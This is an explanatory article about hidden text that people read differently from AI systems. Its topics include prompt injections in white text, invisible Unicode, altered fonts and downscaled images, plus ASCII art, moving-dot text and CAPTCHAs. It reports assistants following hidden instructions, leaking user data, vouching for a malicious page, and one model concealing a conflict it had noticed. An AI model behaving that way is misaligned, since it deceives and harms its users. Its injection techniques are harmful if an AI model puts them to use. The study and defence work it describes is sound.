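Another conference, NeurIPS, did the same later in the year and annoyed some of its reviewers. One reviewer, Sören Auer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, and the conversion made the hidden text visible. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He reversed the rejection when he found hidden text in a second paper.

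Teachers use similar marks in coursework. An essay assignment might contain a sentence in white text asking for the words *Frankenstein* and *banana*. If a student pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot, those words will turn up in the essay. But a blind student whose screen reader reads the sentence aloud might also include them, without having used a chatbot.

In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) describe a tool they built to write the instruction in invisible Unicode characters. The instruction makes the chatbot begin its answer with a reminder about honest work and end with a fixed code that the teacher can search for. They advise teachers to announce that they check for copied answers and to treat a match as a reason to talk with the student. However, an announcement makes the method easier to defeat, because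 students who know about the check can tell the chatbot to ignore instructions in the pasted text. In the authors' tests, prompts that did this nearly always removed the code.

### A court filing and phishing emails

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court. The motion contained a request, in tiny white text, for any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's decision. White text still takes up space, and a court worker noticed that the spacing looked different than in the plaintiff's earlier documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*.

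The court ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. The plaintiff responded with more filings containing hidden text, including a link to a *Nosferatu* video. At the hearing, the plaintiff called the first hidden text an audit of the court's AI systems and the later ones a joke, according to Masnick's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Techdirt, 14 August 2026). Masnick also mentions lawyers who were fined after trying hidden instructions in a Brazilian labor court earlier that year.

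In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails with one message for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that check the sender's reputation. The visible text included a password-protected attachment. If the recipient ignored the attachment, hidden text could lead the assistant to describe the email as genuine or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

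The recipient is a safeguard here, because people who read an email may spot something wrong, but a summary replaces their reading with the assistant's. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority task. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Mascellino gives no figures for how often an assistant followed the hidden text.

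### A quiz with an extra problem

The hidden text in these cases was meant to influence a decision. In November 2026 Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, described a test in which one hidden item was just extra homework. The test used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Both had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The PDF of the second version also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem:

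*t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0

It also contained requests for the AI system to name its maker and version, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a line from *The Shining*. Two of the visible problems were stored in the wrong order.

Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered one, both also solved the sixth problem correctly (*t* is 3 or 8). Claude explained that the problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved it after stating that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions.

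Both assistants ignored the requests addressed to an AI system and put the visible problems in their printed order. Only the item that looked like part of the job misled them. Howard ran each combination once, so the four answer sheets can't show how often this happens.

### Noticing, mentioning and obeying

Claude and Codex noticed the hidden problem, mentioned it and solved it anyway. But a model can also notice hidden text without mentioning it, or follow the text without noticing anything odd. An answer shows only whether the model mentioned or followed the text. If it did neither, the text may never have reached the model.

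Khodayari and colleagues measured both visible responses. They took 100 different instructions from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarize the pages, each in four formats. People then checked all 5,200 answers.

| Models | Followed the instruction | Mentioned it | Failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
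| Closed | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Even the closed models, including OpenAI's, mentioned the instruction only a quarter of the time. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

The models also followed more of the instructions in plain text (3.9%) than in HTML (1.1%), probably because the HTML shows that a sentence is hidden. Part of the gap comes from models that couldn't process the longer HTML at all.

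In other tests, models followed hidden instructions far more often. Before ICML used its hidden instructions, the organizers tried them on leading models, and most of them included the requested phrases over 80% of the time. In August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested their invisible coursework instruction on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both added the code in all six runs.

The kind of request may explain much of the difference. Nearly all the web instructions were for the model to drop its task and do something else, and developers train models to resist such instructions. The conference and coursework instructions, like Howard's sixth problem, were for a small addition to an answer the user wanted anyway. A pasted assignment is also part of the user's own message, where a model has more reason to follow instructions.

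Aiersilan and colleagues saw three responses from current chatbots. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced the code, probably because OpenAI removes the invisible characters before the model receives them. Grok and Gemini followed the hidden instructions without mentioning them. Claude Opus 5 told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarized them and didn't follow them. When the researchers also asked Grok for an answer with no extra lines, it identified the conflict in its written reasoning and followed the hidden instructions, but didn't mention the conflict in its answer.

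Hidden statements of fact are harder to catch than hidden instructions. Li hid a false claim about a security certificate in a Word report and asked AI products about the report ten times each in October 2026. Gemini, Claude's chat assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI repeated the claim without comment every time. Claude Code did so in two of its ten trials, and ChatGPT and Google's Antigravity never did.

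Claude's chat assistant and Claude Code come from the same company, so the way each product reads files probably matters more than the model. Claude Code and Antigravity unpack the Word file and can detect that the sentence is marked as hidden. When Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text, all three repeated the claim in every trial. A false certificate sounds as plausible as a real one, and nothing in the text showed that the sentence had been hidden.

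### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

A similar gap can occur in pictures, which have no stored text to extract. People usually see a picture at full size, but many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to a model.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Reducing its width and height to a quarter keeps one pixel in sixteen. Suppose the kept pixels spell *garden* and the rest show a dark wall. At full size, the scattered dots of the word blend into the wall. The small version contains only those dots, so the word is easy to read.

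Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Some old pixels count much more than others, so changing a few of those can greatly alter the small picture while barely affecting the large one. The result depends on the exact method, so a picture prepared for one program may not work on another.

Quiring and colleagues analyzed this weakness in 2020 and proposed a defense. The concern then was that a vision system might mistake one object or scene for another. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that shrinking an image could also reveal instructions to AI assistants. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports successful tests on several Google products, including Gemini's website and Google Assistant on a phone, and on an assistant called Genspark. In one demonstration, an assistant that could use tools without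 asking for permission sent a user's calendar data to an outsider.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies the same problem in models that read pictures and in agents that browse the web. It counts a case only if the model's answer shows signs of the instruction after resizing but not at the original size. If a system shrinks a screenshot before the model reads it, the model can therefore receive different text than a person sees on the same screen.

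Google's Vertex AI Studio made the difference especially hard to notice because it displayed the large picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload size so that the system doesn't need to shrink pictures. If it must shrink them, it should show the user the picture the model will receive.

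## How can a font make a page show one text and its file contain another?

A font normally draws the letter "a" for the code point of "a", but the font format doesn't enforce this. If a font draws a different letter, a person reads one text on the page and a program that extracts the stored characters gets another. A search for invisible text won't detect the mismatch, because all the text is visible. Normalisation won't correct it if the file contains only ordinary letters.

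### A three-letter alphabet

Every font has a table that lists the glyph for each code. Imagine a font with only three letters and an altered table:

| Stored letter | An ordinary font draws | The altered font draws |
|---|---|---|
| t | t | e |
| e | e | a |
| a | a | t |

This font displays a stored *tea* as *eat* and a stored *eat* as *ate*. The table acts as a substitution cipher, in which each letter always stands for another, and the font is the key. A browser applies the key when it displays the text. A text extractor doesn't use fonts, so it returns *tea* where a reader sees *eat*.

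### Two tables in a PDF

One table in a PDF font maps each code in the text to the glyph that the viewer draws. The codes needn't be Unicode code points, so the font can include a second table that maps them to characters, which lets people search and copy the text and lets screen readers speak it. Text extractors use the second table, and Liu and Ming point out that the PDF standard doesn't require it to match the first.

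The text on the page and the text in the file sometimes differ by accident. DAISY's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose second table turned the capitals V, I and X into lower case in about 175 places. Two extraction methods returned *COvID-19* and *SUv*, while programs that read pictures of the pages got *COVID* and *SUV*.

Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026), in *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, created such disagreements on purpose. They gave six platforms PDFs that looked normal but had altered fonts. Most systems that relied on text extraction got the wrong text, but those that used OCR did not, because OCR works from the rendered page, after the font's substitution.

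When Liu and Ming changed only the second table, seven of ten programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text returned text that did not match the page they displayed. All six tools that only prepare text for other software also returned the false text.

Newer AI services haven't removed the problem. OpenAI's service stopped passing on three kinds of hidden text between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but still passed on the false text from altered font tables. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 of Liu and Ming's mismatches in files of up to 80 pages, apparently because it read images of the pages. In a 120-page file, 21 of the mismatches got through, including the altered font table, and the user got no notice that the service had changed how it read the file.

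An unusual font table is weak evidence of an attack. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged incomplete font information in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. They inspected 30 of these and found them all harmless. Most were by-products of TeX, the typesetting software many scientists use. Structures that replace the extracted text with something else appeared in only 0.02% of the papers and 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web.

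### Instructions that look like something else

White text leaves a blank space on the page, which is how a court worker noticed the hidden request in the Connecticut filing. An altered font fills that space with other words. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, describes an instruction to the AI reviewer that appears on the page as a harmless copyright notice.

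Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, tested how models respond to such instructions. They put them in web pages and PDFs and asked the models to read the documents. The instructions tried to steer the answer toward a company's slogan or a political view. The table shows how often they succeeded:

| Instruction | Web page | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 46.7% | 70.0% |
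| Political view | 20.0% | 63.3% |

The researchers suggest that the code around a web page's text interfered with the instructions. Of the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-4.1 followed the instructions most often, 77% of the time for slogans and 80% for political views.

In another experiment, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool for sending email and a chat history containing invented personal data. Disguised text in an uploaded document instructed it to send some of the data to an outsider. With the most direct wording, Claude sent names in 50% of 60 chats and ages in 67%, but never sent Social Security or credit card numbers. The attack succeeded more often under some other conditions, even for card numbers, but in the paper's regression only the sensitivity of the data had a statistically clear effect.

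These rates measure how readily the models obeyed the instructions, which reached them in plain letters, as they would from white text or an HTML comment. The font's role is to keep a person from noticing the instructions. The rates don't measure how well it does this, and the researchers leave a fuller study of that to future work.

### A dangerous page that assistants called safe

A font can also hide text from the assistant and show it to the user. In December 2025 LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page whose stored text was mostly fan fiction about the video game *BioShock*, displayed too small and too dark to see. The visible text was a set of steps that promised a hidden extra from the game, but following them would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. In the file, these steps looked like a block of random characters, which the font turned into readable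 English.

LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. It tested them in modes that read a page's code without rendering it. According to the company's report, published in March 2026, all eleven said the page posed no security concern, and in many cases they encouraged the user to follow the steps.

LayerX doesn't report whether the assistants rejected the same steps in ordinary type, so its test can't confirm that the font caused the failure. The company also doesn't say how many times it asked each assistant.

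Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises people to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. That is good advice for most suspicious pages, but text copied from this one would paste as the random characters in the file. The user would at least see that something was wrong and could then retype the command or send a screenshot.

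### Whose problem is it?

LayerX reported its findings to seven companies. Microsoft accepted the report within a day, asked for 90 days before publication and, by LayerX's account, has fully fixed the problem. The other six closed their reports, for different reasons:

- **Anthropic** said that its program for security reports excludes social engineering, which means tricking people into harmful actions, and problems with the content of a model's answers.
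- **OpenAI** said that the report did not show enough impact to qualify.
- **Google** first gave the report a high priority. In January 2026 it closed the case because the attack relied too heavily on social engineering and Google couldn't identify a scenario with significant harm to users.
- **Perplexity** called the problem a known limitation of language models that read web pages. The user still has to run the commands by hand, much like someone who follows bad advice from any website.
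- **The maker of Dia**, an AI browser, accepts reports of prompt injection only if the assistant leaks sensitive data or takes unauthorized actions.
- **xAI** said that problems with its models belong in a different reporting channel.

LayerX replies that people rely on assistants to describe a page accurately, and that a false assurance can persuade them to do something they would otherwise avoid. It also suggests that Google closed the case because a fix would take too much work, but gives no evidence for this.

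The companies' rules determine which reports their security teams handle, but a report they exclude can still describe a fault in the product. Perplexity is right that the page can't harm anyone who ignores it, but its comparison with bad advice on a website overlooks that this user doubted the advice and asked the assistant to check it. LayerX's most modest recommendation is that an assistant should avoid calling a page safe if it hasn't rendered the page or can't inspect its fonts. This would address much of the complaint with little effort.

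Nobody seems to have published a retest of LayerX's page with newer assistants. Tests of other altered fonts suggest that newer models cope better when the extracted text is obvious nonsense, because this leads them to look at the displayed page. They have no such reason to look when the extracted text makes sense.

### Maryland or Delaware?

In *Noroboto* (2026), a post from the legal document software company Tritium, Drew Miller describes an agreement whose governing-law clause names Maryland on the page and Delaware in the file. When Miller's team asked AI platforms about the Word version, every one reported that Delaware law applied. Most also gave the wrong answer for a PDF.

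The team had started with a cruder method that scrambled the whole document. ChatGPT 5.5 solved an early version as a cipher puzzle, which is possible because a simple substitution preserves the original text's patterns. The team then made the cipher harder, but leading models that could reason at length and run programs still read the document by rendering the pages and using OCR. Some free models failed and made up the contents, and one named "Google, Inc." as a party to the agreement.

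Scrambling only part of a document was more effective. Miller's team disguised a term that extended a duty of confidentiality to the other side's "successors and assigns", then asked platforms whether the agreement contained such a term. Some, especially cheaper ones, answered incorrectly. The team suspects that the software uses any readable text to avoid the expense of rendering and OCR, particularly in long documents.

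These mistakes could matter well before a dispute reaches court. Many companies use AI to sort documents and decide who must approve them. In *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice*, van der Slikke-Kirillov describes a PDF that displays a settlement of $1,400,000 but has a second font table that leads an AI system to read $400. A company that sends only large settlements to a senior lawyer might have a junior employee approve this one. The same trick could mislead someone who signs a contract after reading only an AI summary.

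Miller acknowledges that some people would call a disguised term fraudulent if its author meant to mislead the other side. A court would presumably give great weight to the page both sides could see. But someone who relied on the summary might not discover the difference until the two sides disagreed about the contract.

Banning embedded fonts would prevent the trick in Word files, but lawyers have a good reason to use them, because fonts affect where pages break and page numbers can have legal meaning. Tritium therefore proposes checking the fonts instead. Its program draws letters and digits with the embedded font, reads the picture with OCR and compares the result with the characters the font is supposed to represent. Google's Noto font passed, and a font with M and D swapped failed. The prototype checks only unaccented letters and digits, and OCR errors could produce false alarms, but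 it needs to examine each font only once, however long the document.

### Fonts meant to keep AI out

Some writers want machines to misread their pages. Sans AI, a tool from RMIT University in Melbourne, replaces every character with a random code from a range that Unicode leaves for private use. Only the copy of the font that comes with the document can draw these codes as the right letters. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that the tool's social media version relies on reversed text and Cyrillic look-alikes instead of a font, the same methods that researchers had tried on language systems in 2021.

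*Sans AI reads fine to AI* (The Inclusive Lens, 2026), by a blogger who uses a screen reader, tested a one-page PDF made with the tool. The screen reader announced "content is empty" in two Mac programs and found nothing to read in Chrome. The computer's built-in image recognition produced a three-sentence summary that changed with each scan. Claude also got nothing from text extraction, so it read the page as an image and got every word.

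RMIT acknowledges that systems that read images can still read the words, and says the tool targets mass collection of text. It may work for that purpose, because rendering every page would make collection more expensive. But it leaves a blind reader worse off than an AI system that can look at the page.

ShieldFont, from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, replaces about a quarter of the words in a page's source with decoys. Its font then draws the real words on the screen. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, a program that reads the source finds a sentence about a walk that "dubbed into a overview". The makers provide a way for screen-reader users to unlock the original, but when The Inclusive Lens tried the demo, the screen reader spoke the decoys and no unlock button appeared. The makers advise against using ShieldFont on content that accessibility law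 covers.

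## What can people read that machines cannot?

Machines fail to read some text even when they receive every character or pixel, because the message lies in how the marks are arranged. Examples include letters drawn with other characters, words visible only in the coarse shading of a photograph, and dots that form a word only while they move. People usually read such text easily, but leading models have read almost none of it in several recent tests.

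There are three likely causes. The input format may lose the arrangement before it reaches the model, the model may lack the training to use the arrangement, or it may need more time or other tools to work out the message. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time, for example by sending a picture instead of characters, retraining the model, or letting it run programs.

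### Letters drawn with characters

People have long made pictures out of keyboard characters, known as ASCII art. The pictures can be letters:

```
#   #  ###
#   #   #
#####   #
#   #   #
#   #  ###
```

A person sees *HI*. A language model receives the rows joined into one long line, with a line-break character after each row. The right upright of the H, a column of five marks on the page, becomes characters 5, 16, 26, 36 and 46 in that line. The gaps are uneven because the first row is one character longer than the next three, so the model has to count characters within each row to find the column.

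The tokenizer makes counting harder because it joins neighboring characters into tokens. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, points out that the same vertical stroke can fall in a different token on each row, depending on the characters next to it. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, show a small drawing of a dog that is split into 13 tokens without regard to how the rows line up.

Words set vertically cause the same problem when they stand side by side:

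```
t  m
e  i
a  l
   k
```

When *tea* and *milk* are written vertically side by side, a person can read down the columns, but the model receives the letters in the order t, m, e, i, a, l, k. A single vertical word should be much easier for the model, since its letters still arrive in order with only line breaks between them.

Reading a table takes the same skill, because a number in a table means little without the heading above it. Jia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between how well models recognized character drawings and how well they answered questions about tables.

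### The 2024 recognition test

*ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five families of language models could name letters and digits drawn as ASCII art. One test set had 8,424 drawings of single characters, covering 36 letters and digits in 234 styles each. The other had 8,000 drawings of two to four characters in a row. The table shows how often the best model in each family got the whole answer right.

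| Model | One character | Two to four characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude 2 | 11.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.0% | 0.8% |

The prompt specified whether to expect a letter or a digit, so random guessing would score about 5.6% on single characters. Most of these models scored only about twice that. Showing them solved examples or asking them to reason step by step helped very little.

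Jiang and colleagues say that models struggle to read words drawn with text characters because their training text teaches them what characters mean, not what shapes they form. They also found that the models' safety training worked less reliably on requests that contained these drawn words.

### Reading the characters or seeing the picture

Models have improved since then, especially when they get the drawing as a picture. Jia and colleagues collected 3,526 drawings by artists, covering 359 kinds of thing, and asked models to choose what each one showed from four options. Three people scored 97 to 100% on samples of 100 drawings. GPT-5 scored 87.8% when given the drawings as pictures. It also scored highest of the models when they received the drawings as characters, but far below the people.

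*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with another 5,135 drawings. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62% when it was given characters to 84% when it was given pictures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 57% to 77%. GPT-4o's rose only from 80% to 82%, so the format matters much more for some models than for others. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens, which left the models little room to work anything out.

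Every model that Jia and colleagues tested with both versions did worse than with the picture alone, even though it could have used whichever version was clearer. GPT-5-mini scored 74% with both, ten points less than with the picture alone.

Much of the remaining problem with pictures seems to come from training. From one generation to the next, an open Qwen model fell from 52.3% to 34.8% on Jia and colleagues' drawings, while Google's Gemini rose from 60.7% to 82.6%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the developers of open models had concentrated on reading small print. Open models that scored higher on OCR tests tended to score lower on the drawings, as if they read the individual characters but missed the picture the characters formed.

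Two more results support this explanation. Shrinking the pictures until the characters were illegible raised the newer Qwen model's accuracy from 34.8% back to 52.3%. Retraining it on about 12,000 drawings raised its accuracy to 75.8%, and retraining only the part that processes images did almost as well.

Similar retraining with the drawings given as characters didn't help a Qwen language model, whose accuracy fell from 28.3% to 26.2%. It reached only 35.7% when the training examples also explained each drawing piece by piece. Jia and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the tokenizer is the bottleneck, which would mean the problem lies in the input format.

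A word drawn out of meaningful characters gives a model two things to read: the word and the characters. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) tested whether models shown a picture of a drawn word, such as an insult, could judge its tone. GPT-4o was always right when the word was drawn with the simplest characters, but always wrong with two kinds of character that had more meaning of their own.

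Drawn text is harder still when the model can't guess from context. Chong drew random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than 50 styles. None of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read any string correctly when given the drawings as characters. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, read almost none when given pictures of the drawings.

That score understates how well the models read, because one wrong character made the whole answer count as wrong. A reader who got each character right 90% of the time would fail on about two thirds of 11-character strings. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the pictures were on average 55% similar to the correct strings. Chong also had no human readers for comparison.

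Most of the models answered within a few seconds, and spending so little time might explain some of the failures. But Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest thinking setting, took more than 145 seconds on a simple example from Chong and got one character right. Chong expects that training on such drawings would eventually solve the problem, and sees no reason for the drawings to be fundamentally hard for models that process images.

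### Text that appears when people squint

Models' tendency to see fine detail but miss the larger shape also affects moderation. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. Each image has web addresses, contact details or slogans blended into its broad light and dark areas. People can read the text, sometimes by squinting or stepping back, but models often report no text.

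Scores in this table measure how closely a transcription matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Reader | Original image | Image shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, retrained | 88.6 | 76.1 |

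This bypasses moderation completely, because the model detects nothing objectionable in the photo, while people who see it read the advertisement.

Shrinking an image helped some models a great deal and others not at all. Shrinking removes fine texture, but it also gives the model fewer visual tokens to process, and either change could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues blurred the image while keeping the number of tokens fixed at 64. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 29.2 to 67.0, so the texture was a large part of the problem.

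They also used a simple classifier to check how much of the hidden text survived in the output of the model's image-processing part. The classifier could tell almost perfectly whether a picture contained hidden text. It was much less accurate at identifying the character, though still better than chance. The information therefore reaches the model, but in a form that the model uses poorly.

The retraining used two copies of the model. One copy received the original image, a shrunken version and the correct answer. The other was given only the original and learned to match the first copy's predictions, one word piece at a time. After training on 5,905 examples, the retrained model scored 88.6 on images in the original format, with no extra view or tools. So for this kind of text, the gap comes largely from training. The retrained model became slightly worse at some other tasks, such as reading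 ordinary documents.

### Fonts, lines and blur against OCR

Many older ways of obscuring text no longer work. In 2013 the designer Sang Mun released ZXX, a set of fonts that covered letters with noise, crossings-out and false marks to defeat OCR. According to *Ghost Font*, a page by the font company Mixfont, ChatGPT 5.5 can now read ZXX easily, even in its fastest mode.

Nguyen, Tran and Huynh (2026), in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, a study from Auckland University of Technology, tested four methods of obscuring text on ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini. The researchers wanted to stop students from taking screenshots of restricted course material and having an AI system extract the words. Three methods had little effect:

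- fonts designed to confuse character recognition;
- distorted colors that changed the contrast;
- moving lines that crossed the edges of letters.

The fourth, a cloudy blur that follows the cursor and covers part of the text, made extraction much less accurate. The researchers report that people could still read the page.

The first three methods leave most of each letter's outline in any one screenshot, and models have trained on plenty of messy text. But the blur completely hides some letters in a screenshot. A person can move the cursor to read them, but a model with only one screenshot can't, however well its developers train it. A program could probably recover the whole text by combining several screenshots taken with the cursor in different places, so Nguyen and colleagues' description of the method as potentially future-proof seems optimistic.

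### Words made of moving noise

A single frame of a video can also leave out the whole message. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which every frame looks like random black and white dots. Of these videos, 210 contain words, 156 contain silhouettes of objects, 57 contain moving scenes and 28 contain simple shapes.

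To make a word, a program starts with two random patterns of dots, *F* for the inside of the letters and *B* for the background. The color of the dot at position (*x*, *y*) and time *t* is then

inside the letters: *F*(*x*, *y* + *vt*)

outside the letters: *B*(*x*, *y* − *vt*)

where *v* is the speed. The two patterns slide in opposite directions, and the letters stay where they are. As with the G made of moving dots described earlier, people see the word while the video plays but not in a still frame.

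Six people watched all the videos and typed what they saw. They identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the shapes, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the moving scenes, and rated the words very easy to see.

Every video model tested in the 2025 version of *Time Blindness* scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and all the open models, even when the prompt told them to concentrate on changes over time. Upadhyay and colleagues refer to fifteen models, but the results table lists 27 versions, with 2 to 78 billion parameters where the size is known. The project's website, *Time Blindness* (2026), adds Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer Qwen model, which also scored 0%.

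Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the failure to how these models process video. A model usually receives only a sample of the frames, which discards much of the motion. SpookyBench videos have about 47 frames per second, so a system that kept one per second would lose nearly all of them. The model then looks for objects and layout in each frame separately before combining the results. A frame of noise has no objects or layout, so there is nothing useful to combine.

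To check this, the researchers used ordinary software to calculate where the direction of motion changed, then drew those boundaries on the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0 to 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 0 to 51.5%, though both still failed on nearly all the moving scenes. The information was already in the frames, and the models could read much of it once it was drawn as a visible shape.

Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two models on 400 of these videos, going through the set 30 times, and both still scored 0%. Two other systems, which process only images or video, couldn't learn to tell whether a clip contained anything. The researchers conclude that the models fail because of their design, not their training data.

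That may be right for dots in noise, but 400 videos is a small training set, and models built and trained for motion can do much better on other tasks. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) describes six models that were right 92.5 to 99.2% of the time about whether something in a video was speeding up, slowing down or not moving. Existing open models scored 19.4 to 51.9%. The test involved no reading.

The weakness also appears in ordinary videos. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of oddities such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of oddities in time, such as shuffled frames or reversed actions. A Qwen model was much better than another Qwen model a tenth its size at detecting the first kind, but no better at detecting oddities in time.

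### Ghost Font

Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* reports that on 11 July 2026 Eric Lu, a designer at Mixfont, announced Ghost Font as a "font" that only humans could read. It is a video generator that uses moving dots much as SpookyBench does, but adds a faint decoy message for any AI system that looks for hidden text.

Lu gave the videos to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both read the decoy instead of the message. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent 19 minutes on a screenshot and then made up a message. According to Mixfont, agents that could run code struggled until Lu told them exactly which technique to look for.

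Users soon reported that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable could read the videos without such help. The models wrote programs that compared neighboring frames to work out how each area had moved. The programs then drew a motion map, a still picture with the letters in a different shade from the background, which the models could read like any other picture.

Some of these reports are weak evidence, because Ghost Font's sample message is *GHOST FONT* and its decoy is *WRITTEN IN GHOST FONT*, so a model that found only the decoy could seem to have read the message. But at least one user had typed a different message, and GPT-5.6 returned it.

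Some users also missed the real message and saw only the decoy, particularly on phones. The decoy is a slight difference in overall brightness, which becomes clearer when small dots blur together. To read the real message, users have to see the dots move. Lu concedes that Ghost Font is "pretty hard for humans to read".

### Seeing a message and working it out

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a firmer test in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*. They wanted to use motion in a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They made 600 three-second videos of moving dots. A third showed a string of four characters, a third a rotating object and a third a person performing an action. Each video played in a loop on a web page with six possible answers.

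People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The best AI agent scored 16.8%, about what guessing would give (16.7%). The agents used models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers made a version without the background dots to check whether the agents were just failing to operate the page. They concluded that the main difficulty was the moving background, not the answer format or the browser.

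This result is consistent with the reports about Ghost Font, because the models that read Ghost Font had the video file and could run programs on every frame. Zhang and colleagues' agents could only look at screenshots and click. A screenshot contains one frame, and an agent that takes another a few seconds later misses the motion in between.

The 0% on SpookyBench and the 16.8% here therefore measure what models perceive directly, and both are about as low as they could be. The Ghost Font reports show what a model can work out with tools, but not how often it succeeds. A controlled test would use messages unrelated to any decoy, give current agents the video files and let them run code.

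A safeguard filter rarely has the tools or the time that an agent has. One user reported that GPT-5.6 took more than 13 minutes to read a Ghost Font video, which is far too long for a filter that checks every upload. A filter that samples a few frames could pass a video as harmless noise, even though a person could read the message by watching the video and an agent that receives the same file could then find it.

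GPT-5.6 spent little of that time finding the method. The same user reports that it worked out after three minutes that the message depended on motion, had a picture of the letters after four, and kept analyzing before it answered. The calculation is short. When the background moves steadily, a program can shift one frame to line up its background with the next frame's, then subtract one frame from the other. This largely cancels the background and leaves the letters. An operator who knows the technique can run this calculation on every suspicious video, so the technique protects a message only while operators are unfamiliar with it.

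## What did the contest over CAPTCHAs show?

A CAPTCHA deliberately uses a gap between human and machine reading to keep programs out of a website. For years the usual task was to read distorted letters. Machines could read single distorted letters as well as people by 2005, and whole distorted words by about 2014. Picture puzzles lasted longer, and some new designs still defeat the agents researchers have tried on them. But many websites now rely mainly on signals from the visitor's browser and account.

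### A test with no secrets

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT answered with their own. Each school finished with over 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo had similar trouble with programs that opened thousands of free email accounts every minute.

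The search engine AltaVista built the first practical defense, which asked visitors to read slightly distorted characters before they could register a web page. AltaVista meant it only to stop off-the-shelf OCR. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave such tests a theory in *CAPTCHA*. They defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. They specified current programs because nobody can prove that a test is beyond all programs, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it.

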